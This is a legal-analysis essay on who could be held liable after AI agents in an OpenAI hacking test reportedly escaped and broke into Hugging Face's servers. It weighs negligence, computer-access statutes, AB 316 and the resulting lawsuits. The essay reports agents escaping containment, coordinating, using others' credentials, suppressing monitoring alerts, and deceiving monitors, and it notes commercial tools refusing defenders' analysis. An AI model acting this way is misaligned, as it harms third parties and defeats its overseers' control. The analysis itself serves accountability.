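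Hugging Face's CEO asked OpenAI for computing power, not cash (Jacobs, 2026, *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*). The computing power was to help the Hugging Face community, the many developers who use its site (Shah, 2026, *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*). Later accounts, such as Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*, instead describe the request as compensation.

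Compensation would depend on how much the break-in cost Hugging Face, which Delangue's post did not say. He justified the amount by writing that the attack was unprecedented and "deserves an unprecedented response". His proposal was closer to a contribution to public safety than to damages. It would also have benefited his company, whose business depends on that community.

Jacobs notes that some security researchers blamed the break-in on a badly isolated test. If they are right, there is less reason for an industry-wide response but more reason for OpenAI to pay, since the mistake was its own.

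Shah reported that OpenAI's spokesperson confirmed the meeting but answered questions about the requests only by repeating an earlier statement. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 27 July that OpenAI had agreed to neither request. In early August, Delangue told CNN that the two sides were having good conversations about the computing power, according to the Russian-language report *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026). There is no public evidence that OpenAI has since provided it.

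OpenAI worked with Hugging Face on the forensic investigation, contributed to its published account of the attack, and admitted it to a programme that gives trusted defenders fuller access to OpenAI's models for security work. This access was useful because commercial AI tools had refused to process the malicious code when Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack. The tools could not tell a defender from an attacker, so Hugging Face had to use GLM 5.2, a Chinese open model. But the help required little of OpenAI, and it made Hugging Face more dependent on its attacker's products.

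OpenAI met the request for records only in part. It published extracts and eventually gave METR and Redwood Research most of the relevant transcripts, but limited what they could quote. OpenAI has good reason not to publish everything, since complete records would let other people learn how to carry out the attack. It could still let more researchers study the records under supervision.

Legal risk is a weak excuse for refusing the computing power. Under section 1152 of California's Evidence Code, a claimant cannot prove liability by showing that a company gave or offered something to an injured party as part of a compromise or "from humanitarian motives". OpenAI could therefore provide the computing power without giving Hugging Face much that it could use in court. Doing so might also cost OpenAI well under $100 million if the two sides valued the computing power at the prices OpenAI charges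 its customers.

Smaller victims have less leverage. The owner of the cryptocurrency wallet that an agent used in June cannot summon an executive to a hearing, and newspapers would probably not report the owner's demands. But the owner's loss may be the easiest to repair, because OpenAI would only have to pay the money back.

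## Suing for damages under existing law

Hugging Face could bring three main claims against OpenAI in an American court: negligence, violation of the federal anti-hacking statute, and violation of California's computer-access law. A negligence claim requires proof of carelessness, while the two statutes require proof of intent or knowledge, which is hard to find when no person chose the act. However, the statutes make it easier to recover cleanup costs.

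OpenAI is based in San Francisco, so a court would probably apply California negligence law. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and that the breach caused a loss that the law compensates.

### Whether a developer owes care to strangers

The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI lawsuits, sets out the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries that result from a "want of ordinary care or skill in the management of their property or person". The rule protects strangers as well as customers, just as a driver owes care to pedestrians he has never met.

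A bystander normally doesn't have to protect a stranger from someone else's wrongdoing. OpenAI might invoke this principle and argue that the agents, not its staff, broke in, but it was not a bystander, because it started the agents and could have stopped them.

English judges considered a similar argument in *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970). Seven boys from a youth detention centre were staying on an island in Poole Harbour. While the three officers in charge slept, the boys took one yacht and damaged another. The government argued that it could not be liable for what the boys had freely chosen to do. The House of Lords disagreed, because damage to nearby boats was to be expected if the boys got away. By the same reasoning, an AI agent's choices probably shouldn't free its operator from a duty of care.

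One of the judges, Lord Diplock, would have limited the duty to people with property near the place of escape. Physical distance provides no such limit on the internet, so OpenAI could object that it would owe a duty to every company with a server. Hugging Face has a good answer. It stores datasets and test material for much of the AI industry, which made it a likelier target than most for agents trying to beat a test.

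### How much care the law demands

In January 1944 a barge carrying flour broke loose in New York Harbor and sank. Its attendant had been away for 21 hours, and if he had been on board he could have called for help in time to save it. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner should have kept someone there. He answered with some simple algebra, now called the Hand formula. Care is due when its cost, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

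B < P × L

In an example with invented numbers, pausing a hacking test for two weeks would cost a developer $500,000 in idle staff and delay, and an escape into another company's systems would do $20 million of damage. Before any warning, the chance of such an escape is 1%. The expected loss is $200,000, less than the cost of pausing, so the developer may carry on. Then its staff discover that agents have taken over an internal service. The chance is now 10% and the expected loss is $2 million, so the developer ought to pause. The expected loss exceeds the cost of pausing once the chance of an escape is above 2.5%.

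This version assumes that a pause removes the danger completely. A precaution may only reduce the risk, so a court should compare B with the loss that the precaution would avoid.

| Precaution (invented numbers, L = $20 million) | Cost (B) | Chance of harm without it | Chance of harm with it | Expected loss avoided | Care due? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause before the warning | $500,000 | 1% | 0% | $200,000 | No |
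| Pause after the warning, with a complete repair | $500,000 | 10% | 0% | $2 million | Yes |
| Pause after the warning, with a repair that halves the risk | $500,000 | 10% | 5% | $1 million | Yes |
| Second model to review risky actions, before the warning | $50,000 | 1% | 0.2% | $160,000 | Yes |

The last row matters for OpenAI because the law can require an easy precaution even when nothing has gone wrong yet. OpenAI already had a reviewing model in its commercial coding agent, so using it in the July test would probably have taken little extra effort. A warning matters more for burdensome precautions, such as stopping the test.

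Rare disasters can also change the result. If the same test carried a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $5 billion disaster, that would add $500,000 to the expected loss, equal to the cost of the pause. But nobody can measure such a small chance reliably, and two honest experts' estimates could easily differ by a factor of a hundred.

American juries rarely apply this formula. Judges in California ask them what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same situation, and the formula is mostly a way to organise the arguments. It is closer to being law in New South Wales, where the Civil Liability Act directs courts to consider the probability of harm, its likely seriousness and the burden of precautions. The Act also includes the social value of the risky activity, which would help a developer that was testing a model to make it safer.

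### Proving carelessness in a new field

Gabriel Weil, a Houston law professor, thinks the main obstacle to a claim is proving fault. In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, he points out that the usual practical obstacles are absent, since OpenAI has identified itself, can afford to pay and has admitted weakening its safeguards. But Hugging Face would still have to establish what counts as reasonable care in training, testing and containing such a model. That would be difficult because developers themselves cannot verify whether a model is aligned, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence.

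Weil wrote in July that Hugging Face's best argument was that OpenAI had unreasonably relaxed the models' safeguards. He doubted it would succeed, given what OpenAI knew at the time and the benefits of testing a less constrained model. His view was reasonable before August, when OpenAI published a technical report disclosing the June alert and the July takeover. Those events give Hugging Face a better argument than the one Weil considered.

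That argument concerns the decision to restart the test on 7 July. Even the best researchers would struggle to say whether OpenAI trained its model carefully. But a jury can consider, without a theory of alignment, whether a company should restart a test two days after finding that the agents in it had taken control of the company's own software. Ordinary security engineers could testify about that.

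OpenAI might say that its rivals ran their tests in much the same way. Hand rejected a similar defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), where two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios and missed the weather reports. Few tug owners then supplied radios, but Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Common practice is evidence of reasonable care, but it isn't conclusive. The defence would be especially weak for protections that OpenAI was already using in its own products.

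Another old doctrine, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), would help less. It lets a court infer that someone in a warehouse was careless when a barrel of flour falls out of the window onto a passer-by, because barrels don't usually fall out of windows otherwise. Under this doctrine, Hugging Face wouldn't have to identify a particular mistake, but nobody has enough experience of AI agents to know whether they usually escape only when someone has been careless.

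Hugging Face could get much of the missing evidence through discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. It could ask who approved the restart and what that person had read. But discovery is slow and expensive, and OpenAI could use it to demand Hugging Face's own security records.

### Foreseeability after the first incident

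A defendant is negligent only if it should have foreseen the danger. In American law, the general kind of harm usually has to be foreseeable, but the details do not. A court would therefore ask whether OpenAI should have expected its agents to escape and attack outside systems. OpenAI could lose on this point even if nobody could have predicted that hundreds of agents would cooperate.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks that OpenAI could rely on the lack of precedent if it were sued, but that later defendants could not. The Straits Times quoted him as saying that foreseeability "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen".

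This is clearly right about other developers. Before July, a small AI company could have said that it had never heard of an agent breaking into a stranger's servers during a test. By October, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed such cases, so the company could no longer have said this. Running the same test with the same precautions might therefore have gone from defensible in June to negligent in October.

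Calo's point helps OpenAI less than it first appears to, because OpenAI had earlier incidents of its own. In May its staff saw agents reach the internet without permission, and in July they found agents in control of an internal service. A claimant may rely on what the defendant knew, even if the rest of the industry did not know it.

The more incidents a company finds by investigating its agents, the more harm it can foresee, but avoiding investigation would not reliably protect it from liability. Courts also ask what a careful company would have found out, so a developer that avoided looking for incidents could not safely claim ignorance once its competitors had published theirs.

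### Connecting the carelessness to the break-in

Hugging Face would have to show that the break-in probably would not have happened if OpenAI had taken reasonable care. How easy this is depends on which mistake it alleges OpenAI made.

The restart is again the best choice, because agents were back on the internet within about a day of it and could not have attacked anyone three days later if the test had stayed off. The lack of a reviewing model is a slightly harder case. OpenAI's experiments suggest that such a model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions, but OpenAI could argue that agents this persistent would have found another way through. The failure to pass on what a team saw in May is harder still, because Hugging Face would have to show that the news would have reached the right person and that this person would have acted on it.

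OpenAI could also argue that the agents' unexpected behaviour was a new cause that broke the link between the company's mistakes and the damage. Courts sometimes accept this argument when a third person does something extraordinary after the defendant's mistake. They are much less likely to accept it when the later act is the danger that made the defendant's conduct careless. Here the agents got out again, which was the danger in question.

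### Loss that is only financial

Even if Hugging Face proves all of this, its claim could fail because of the kind of loss it suffered. Courts readily award damages in negligence for injury, property damage and the financial losses that follow from them. They are much more reluctant when the only loss is financial.

In the English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972), careless workmen cut the power to a steel factory. The factory could recover the value of the metal that spoiled in its furnace and the profit it would have made on that metal, but not the profit on the metal it would have melted later that day if the power had stayed on.

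California has a similar rule. In 2015, gas began to leak from an underground storage site near Los Angeles, and thousands of residents moved out for months. Local businesses lost customers and sued the gas company. In 2019 the state's supreme court rejected their claims because the leak had not injured the owners or damaged their property. The court worried that if it allowed these claims, there would be no sensible place to stop, since the businesses' suppliers had also lost money, and so had the suppliers' suppliers.

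OpenAI could argue that its agents read and copied files but damaged nothing, so Hugging Face's costs were purely financial. It could cite *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), in which the same court held that a former employee's mass emails were not a trespass on Intel's computers because they neither damaged nor slowed the machines.

Hugging Face has a better case than either Intel or the shopkeepers. The agents took complete control of at least one server and altered a private code repository, which looks more like interference with property than an unwanted email does. Hugging Face was also the company the agents attacked, so its claim doesn't raise the problem of endless claimants. But courts have disagreed about similar questions in data-breach cases, so Hugging Face could not count on winning this point.

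The size of Hugging Face's loss is also unknown outside the company. Weil mentions a potentially costly clean-up, but Hugging Face has not published a figure.

### Sharing the fault

OpenAI would probably blame others as well. Agents escaped through flaws in JFrog's software and then spread quickly through Hugging Face's systems. A lawyer for OpenAI would ask why Hugging Face's internal defences had not slowed them.

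California juries can divide fault by percentage. Suppose Hugging Face lost $2 million and a jury gave 70% of the fault to OpenAI, 20% to JFrog and 10% to Hugging Face. (These numbers are also invented.) Hugging Face could not recover its own 10%, leaving $1.8 million. For financial losses like these, California lets a victim collect the full remainder from any one of the other parties at fault. Hugging Face could therefore collect all $1.8 million from OpenAI, which could then try to recover JFrog's $400,000 share, though the contract between the two companies might limit that amount. The Indian Express reports that one expert compared this to a homeowner suing a shop over a faulty product and the shop then pursuing the manufacturer.

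The case against Hugging Face looks fairly weak on the public facts. The company detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and the exposed credentials that the agents used belonged to its users. It may have made mistakes that it has not disclosed, though mistakes would not stop it from being a victim.

In *Carroll Towing*, the barge's owner was one of the victims, and Hand used his formula to decide whether it should bear part of its own loss. Precautions are a burden for victims too, and a firm of about 200 people cannot reasonably prepare for everything that 700 agents working nonstop might try.

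### Whose intent counts

A victim can avoid the argument about financial loss by suing under the computer-access laws. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (*Title 18, § 1030* of the U.S. Code) covers anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and obtains information from it. A victim can sue if it lost at least $5,000 within a year, including the cost of responding to the attack, assessing the damage and restoring its systems. Hugging Face very probably spent more than that.

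California's equivalent, *Section 502* of the Penal Code (2024), covers a person who "knowingly and without permission accesses or causes to be accessed" any computer. It lets the victim recover the reasonable cost of checking whether the intruder changed anything.

| | Negligence | Federal act | Section 502 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct and state of mind | Failure to take reasonable care | Intentional access without authorisation | Knowing access, or knowingly causing access, without permission |
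| Clean-up costs | Uncertain if the loss is only financial | Yes, if losses reach $5,000 in a year | Yes, including the cost of checking for damage |
| Victim's legal fees | Usually not | Usually not | At the court's discretion |
| Time limit | Two or three years, depending on the harm | Two years | Three years |

It is difficult to find somebody who had the necessary intent. The agents apparently intended to get into Hugging Face, in whatever sense an agent can intend something. But as Weil notes, Congress wrote the federal act with human intentions in mind, and an AI system is not a person whom anyone can sue.

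OpenAI's staff intended the agents to hack, but only the targets in the test. Similarly, a man who deliberately fires a gun at a target on his own land and hits a neighbour's window did not intend to break the window.

A third possibility is the company itself, which can act only through people. In 1987 a federal appeals court accepted that a bank knew everything its employees collectively knew. By that reasoning, OpenAI knew in July both that its agents had reached the internet and that they were working together, even if no single person knew both. But courts are reluctant to infer a company's intention by combining what its employees knew, since employees can each know part of a danger without planning to hack anyone.

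The federal act mentions recklessness only for damage that follows an intentional access. Those provisions would not cover a company that recklessly ran its agents without meaning them to enter anyone's computer. This limit strengthens Calo's doubts about a prosecution. Even under his test of recklessness, a prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that OpenAI's staff were substantially certain a crime would occur, even though they had made repairs before restarting the test.

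### Wilful blindness

A defendant can't escape liability by deliberately avoiding the facts. Lawyers call this wilful blindness. If a man agrees to drive a locked suitcase across a border for $5,000 and deliberately doesn't ask what is in it, a jury can treat him as if he knew it contained drugs. Under the test the US Supreme Court set out in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

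The leaders who restarted the test had failed to find out about the agents' message board, which is different from deliberately avoiding the knowledge. The reported warning to executives about weak monitoring comes closer to showing deliberate avoidance. If documents showed that someone had refused better monitoring because of what it might reveal, OpenAI would be in serious trouble. The explanation in the press, that the tests had to go ahead quickly, suggests haste rather than a wish to stay ignorant.

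Wilful blindness can substitute for knowledge but less easily for intent, so it would be more useful under section 502 than under the federal act. Section 502 also suits Hugging Face better because "causes to be accessed" fairly describes what a developer does when its agents break in. Playtech reports that a safety group has sued OpenAI under California's unfair competition law, accusing it of breaking section 502. *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Atkins, 2026) reports the group's allegation that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control. But OpenAI could have known that its agents had misbehaved without knowing that they were entering another company's servers, and there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew they were doing so between 11 and 13 July.

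Later incidents may fit existing law more easily. If California's account of the episode on 20 September is correct, OpenAI's systems detected the agent within minutes, but the run continued for two hours. Whether OpenAI "knew" during those two hours may depend on whether an unread alert counts as knowledge. In October, Trajectory Labs' researchers moved their experiment to a copy of Epoch AI's website after agents had started probing the real one. If the researchers had already noticed the probing, they would struggle to claim surprise when some of the agents returned to the real site.

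### Amazon v. Perplexity

The most relevant appeal decision so far concerned an AI shopping agent. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional agent that can find and buy products. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the agent out of its online store. Perplexity did not comply, and the agent did not identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued under both computer-access laws. In March 2026, a trial judge who thought the case was close ordered Perplexity to stop while the lawsuit continued.

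On 4 August the federal appeals court that covers California cancelled that order. Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, writing for a panel of three judges, concluded that Amazon would probably fail to show that Perplexity had "accessed" its computers at all. His reasoning had three steps:

1. The federal act applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person. However advanced the agent is, it is a tool.
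2. To access a computer is to enter it. The agent worked through the customer's own browser, which sent pictures of the screen to Perplexity and received instructions back. Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly.
3. The person who entered Amazon's store was therefore the customer, with the agent's help.

The court also worried that ruling for Amazon might make Perplexity's customers accomplices to a crime because they had asked an agent to shop for them. The federal act is mainly a criminal law, so judges resolve real doubts about its meaning in the defendant's favour.

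The Hugging Face break-in had almost none of these features. No customer sent OpenAI's agents or lent them a password. OpenAI was both the developer and the operator, so a court could not attribute the access to anyone else. The agents broke into servers, which is what Congress wrote the federal act to prevent, so a court would have less reason to fear making everyday behaviour a crime.

The ruling may even help victims a little. If an agent is a tool, a company can't easily blame the agent for the intrusion, and a court has to look for whoever was using it. But the decision addressed who entered and did not address intent. Perplexity's customers plainly intended to visit Amazon, while nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended to enter Hugging Face's servers.

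Smith did not decide whether a developer might control an agent so closely that the developer itself gains entry, or whether Perplexity could be liable in negligence. ZwillGen, a law firm, says the court also did not consider whether Perplexity had acted without authorisation or whether Amazon had lost the required $5,000.

The opinion also discusses an older case in which the same court held Power Ventures liable. The company had caused messages to appear on Facebook, and kept doing so after Facebook sent a letter telling it to stop. If a victim sends a developer such a letter about its agents and the developer leaves them running, the developer will find it much harder to say that it never intended the access.

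Finally, the court noted that Amazon could still control its customers through its terms of service. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, so if it had agreed not to enter other users' accounts, Hugging Face might sue it for breach of contract, even if OpenAI was not careless and meant no harm. OpenAI would probably reply that agents using other people's credentials were not acting under its customer account. Such contracts also often limit how much either side can recover.

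### What AB 316 changes

California's Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the Civil Code. Under that section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not assert that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Before 2026, a developer could try to argue that the AI system, rather than the company, was to blame.

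Under AB 316, if Hugging Face sued for negligence, OpenAI could not defend itself simply by saying that no human had directed the agents. The law firm Baker Botts calls this prohibition "narrow but targeted". It does not create a new kind of claim or make anyone who was not at fault pay for harm. A defendant may still offer evidence about causation and foreseeability, and argue that someone else was partly to blame.

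The California Senate Rules Committee knew of no defendant that had won with the defence that AB 316 removed. Its one example was from Canada, where Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars.

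The trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. They feared courts would read it as banning any evidence about how an AI system had behaved, even evidence that helped show what caused the harm or whether anyone could have foreseen it. Legislators amended the bill in September 2025 to protect such evidence. This was fair, since a company that could not have foreseen the harm should be able to say so.

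It also allows a defense that is close to the one it bars. OpenAI can't argue that it isn't liable because its agents acted autonomously, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen what they would do. Its main evidence for that would be how autonomously they acted. Judges will have to tell juries to consider this evidence only when deciding whether the harm was foreseeable, and that instruction will be hard to follow.

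AB 316 might have more effect when a jury divides the fault. The law preserves arguments about the fault of "any other person or entity". An AI agent is not a person, and OpenAI would have trouble arguing that its own software is a separate entity when the same law forbids it to blame that software. A jury should therefore not be able to reduce OpenAI's share by assigning, say, 40% of the fault to the agents.

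The new law does not change the requirement to prove intent. A claimant under section 502 must still prove that the defendant acted knowingly, and a defendant who argues that nobody knew is denying part of the claim rather than blaming the AI system. California also cannot amend the federal act.

### Why Hugging Face has not sued

Hugging Face has the clearest claim. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, has said publicly that companies should be accountable for attacks by their agents, but he said on 31 July that Hugging Face would not take legal action at that time.

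His reasons were mainly practical. He told CNN that Hugging Face, with about 200 employees, had neither the resources nor the desire for a long court battle with one of the largest AI developers, according to *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой*. He added that cooperation in AI mattered more at present than confrontation. An American company normally pays its own lawyers even if it wins, so a lawsuit over a modest clean-up bill could cost more than it recovered.

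The two companies had also worked together on the investigation since 20 July, and Hugging Face had accepted access to OpenAI's models for its defence. Delangue had a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI while he was asking it for $100 million of computing power. TechSpot (2026) describes this as treating the attack as a problem for the whole field rather than one company's failure. This approach was generous, but it left nobody to ask a court whether OpenAI had been careless.

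Delangue's description of the break-in sounds rather like a negligence claim. In CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), he compares the agents to a dishwasher, which people trust to run by itself but which causes problems if someone puts in the wrong product. He said that engineers had built an autonomous system and "made some mistakes". He also said that Hugging Face had reported the attack to the authorities, which he believed it was required to do.

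In September the chip maker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $13 billion (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji*). Nvidia could easily afford a lawsuit, but it has less reason to sue than an independent Hugging Face did, because it sells chips to OpenAI and has invested in it. A purchase of this kind does not normally end a company's legal claims, and Hugging Face would have until July 2028 to sue under the federal act and until July 2029 under section 502. Once Nvidia owns the company, though, it can decide whether Hugging Face sues.

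Others could sue too, including Hugging Face's users and the Modal customer whose application the agents took over. The Indian Express also lists a hacked company's workers, and its shareholders if the attack reduces its value. Most would have smaller losses than Hugging Face and would find it just as hard to prove fault.

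## Court orders and penalties sought by states and public-interest groups

Others can sue OpenAI even though Hugging Face decided not to. A state can go to court to protect the public whether or not the victim wants it to. California also lets private groups challenge unlawful business practices that have caused them to lose money, and a nonprofit relied on this law to file what appears to be the first lawsuit over the break-in. These claimants mostly want to change how OpenAI tests its models, rather than collect the kind of damages that Hugging Face could have claimed.

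### What a court can order besides damages

Suppose a haulage company saves $300,000 by skipping brake inspections, and one of its lorries rolls into a shop and does $50,000 of damage. Damages would give the shop's owner $50,000. An injunction would require the company to inspect its brakes in future, and a judge could punish it for contempt if it disobeyed. Disgorgement would take away the $300,000, because the company gained it by breaking the rules. A civil penalty would make the company pay the government for each violation, regardless of what it gained or the shop lost.

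KPBS reports that California is seeking "monetary damages" from OpenAI. But the remedies that IBTimes UK lists would not pay for Hugging Face's clean-up. They are injunctions, civil penalties, disgorgement and the return of money or property that OpenAI acquired through unfair competition.

Disgorgement would also be hard to calculate. OpenAI never sold the research model that did most of the damage, so the state would have to look for other gains, such as money OpenAI saved by not monitoring its tests enough or money it earned from customers who believed its safety promises.

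### LASST v. OpenAI

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said in Politico's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) that he wanted "somebody" to sue after Hugging Face indicated that it would not and Nvidia agreed to buy the company.

As far as LASST knows, no AI agent has ever hacked it. This rules out a direct claim under section 502, California's computer-access law, because only the owner or lessee of the affected computer or data can bring one. LASST therefore relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. A claimant can show that a practice is unlawful by pointing to a breach of almost any other law. LASST's main argument has three steps:

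1. OpenAI broke section 502 when its agents entered Hugging Face's computers.
2. Breaking section 502 in the course of business is an unlawful business practice.
3. LASST lost money because of this practice, so it can ask a court to stop it.

The nonprofit LASST must first prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. It alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (quoted in Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). It also alleges that OpenAI took or used data without permission and introduced a "computer contaminant", the law's term for code such as viruses (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026).

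To support these allegations, LASST points to OpenAI's decisions to switch off its cyber safeguards and to give the agents tasks they could not solve as intended. According to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*, LASST also accuses the company of supervising the agents poorly once the safeguards were off. These facts are good evidence of carelessness but poor evidence of knowledge, which LASST must still prove despite AB 316.

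LASST's second argument, which does not depend on knowledge, is that OpenAI is unfairly "externalizing the harms" of unsafe decisions by leaving other people to bear the consequences of its risks. Lotz connects this with a letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organisations to make cyber defence an immediate priority. In effect, LASST accuses OpenAI of creating a danger and then telling everyone else to protect themselves from it. That is a reasonable moral complaint, but it is hard to predict how a judge would treat it because California's courts have never settled on a single test of unfairness.

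### Whether LASST can sue at all

A private claimant under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property. LASST says it had to "divert resources from its normal activities" to educate regulators and the public about the break-in, as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*.

California's supreme court accepted a similar argument in 2023. The California Medical Association had sued the insurer Aetna over a policy that discouraged doctors from referring patients outside its network. The association's staff had spent more than 200 hours responding to the policy. The court held that such costs can count as a loss if an organisation incurs them to protect a mission it already had, and not merely to prepare for the lawsuit.

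OpenAI's best argument is probably that LASST exists to make technology safer, so explaining a dangerous AI incident is its normal activity. LASST would have a stronger case if it could name the work it gave up and show how many hours its staff spent on the break-in before they began preparing the lawsuit. It would have had more trouble in federal court, because the US Supreme Court held in 2024 that an organisation can't gain the right to sue simply by spending money to oppose what the defendant did.

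### The order that LASST wants

LASST asks the court to bar OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" computers without authorisation. OpenAI could have obeyed such an order in July and its agents would still have attacked Hugging Face, because nobody at the company seems to have known about the break-in while it was happening.

LASST also wants an order against unlawful or unfair business practices. Judges dislike orders that only tell a company to obey the law, because they leave the company unsure what it must do differently. Whitmer told Lotz that he wants AI companies to change their development processes. An order that achieved this would have to name particular practices, such as having a second model review risky actions in every hacking test, or having staff stop a run as soon as an agent reaches the internet without permission.

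OpenAI calls the break-in a serious incident but says the lawsuit is "completely without merit". In its public statement, the company does not say which part of LASST's argument it disputes. Whitmer told Politico that the same law would apply to incidents at other AI companies.

### California v. OpenAI

In September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He then served OpenAI with a subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into its cybersecurity incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On 16 November he sued OpenAI Group, the company that runs the business, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls the case the first a state has brought over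 the cyberattacks.

The state claims unfair competition and public nuisance. On the unfair competition claim, it has important advantages over LASST. An attorney general can sue without having lost money. The state can also challenge OpenAI's statements and testing practices, which people at the company chose, without proving that anyone intended to enter Hugging Face's servers.

California alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped, according to CBS News. Bonta writes that the models in fact "fail to follow instructions, cheat on tasks, conceal and attempt to deceive monitors", as quoted in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

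To win on this point, the state has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public, but not that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone. OpenAI helped the state's case in August when it admitted in a technical report that it had monitored its models' reasoning much less in research tests than in its staff's coding work. If OpenAI had promised constant oversight of those tests, the promise was misleading.

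Under the reasoning of a 2002 decision by California's supreme court, the state's law on misleading business statements could cover factual claims about how OpenAI makes and tests its models. OpenAI could reply that people choose ChatGPT because it is useful, and pay no attention to how the company runs its hacking tests. But the 2002 case raised a similar question. A Californian had sued Nike in 1998 over its statements about working conditions in the factories that made its shoes, and the court held that the law could cover those statements even though they were not about the shoes themselves.

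California also challenges the testing itself. It alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), citing in part OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks over nearly a decade. These general warnings do not show that OpenAI expected its own agents to attack anyone. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports a better argument, that OpenAI kept testing more powerful models despite evidence that its security could not reliably contain them. The restart on 7 July is a good example of this.

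Some of the state's evidence is more recent. According to Boone, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. About a month later, OpenAI published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. Both disclosures support the state's request for court-ordered safeguards, though neither proves what OpenAI knew in July.

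### What OpenAI has admitted and what it disputes

OpenAI has admitted that its agents broke into Hugging Face and that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals. The state says that OpenAI has also admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times. OpenAI has not admitted that it misled anyone or broke the law, and no court had ruled on either claim when IBTimes UK reported on the filing.

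California and OpenAI also disagree about how well the company has cooperated. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes the state's allegation that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Detrow and Myrow, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times. Both accounts could be true, because a company can give many briefings and still avoid the hardest questions.

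Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Detrow and Myrow that the lawsuit could lead a judge to order better monitoring and other safeguards, and that discovery could produce a fuller account of what happened. That account would be especially useful because METR agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. However, much of the evidence from discovery may stay private if the two sides settle before a trial.

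California wants a more practical order than LASST does. It would require OpenAI to use monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

### How much OpenAI might have to pay

California is asking for a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total depends almost entirely on what a judge counts as one violation. The table multiplies $2,500 by some illustrative counts, which are not predictions.

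| What counts as one violation | Number | Penalty for one defendant | Penalty for both defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole Hugging Face break-in | 1 | $2,500 | $5,000 |
| Each loss of control | 80 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Each agent that joined the attack | 700 | $1.75 million | $3.5 million |
| Each action that Hugging Face's investigators recovered | 17,600 | $44 million | $88 million |
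| Each weekly ChatGPT user in California | 9 million | $22.5 billion | $45 billion |

The number of users is OpenAI's own figure from August 2025, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT maker touts how AI benefits Californians amid safety concerns* (2025).

Counting violations by the number of users has some basis in California law. In a 1973 case about encyclopedia sellers, the state's supreme court counted violations by the number of people the sellers had misled. But most ChatGPT users have probably never read anything about how OpenAI tests its models, so the state could not fairly count all of them.

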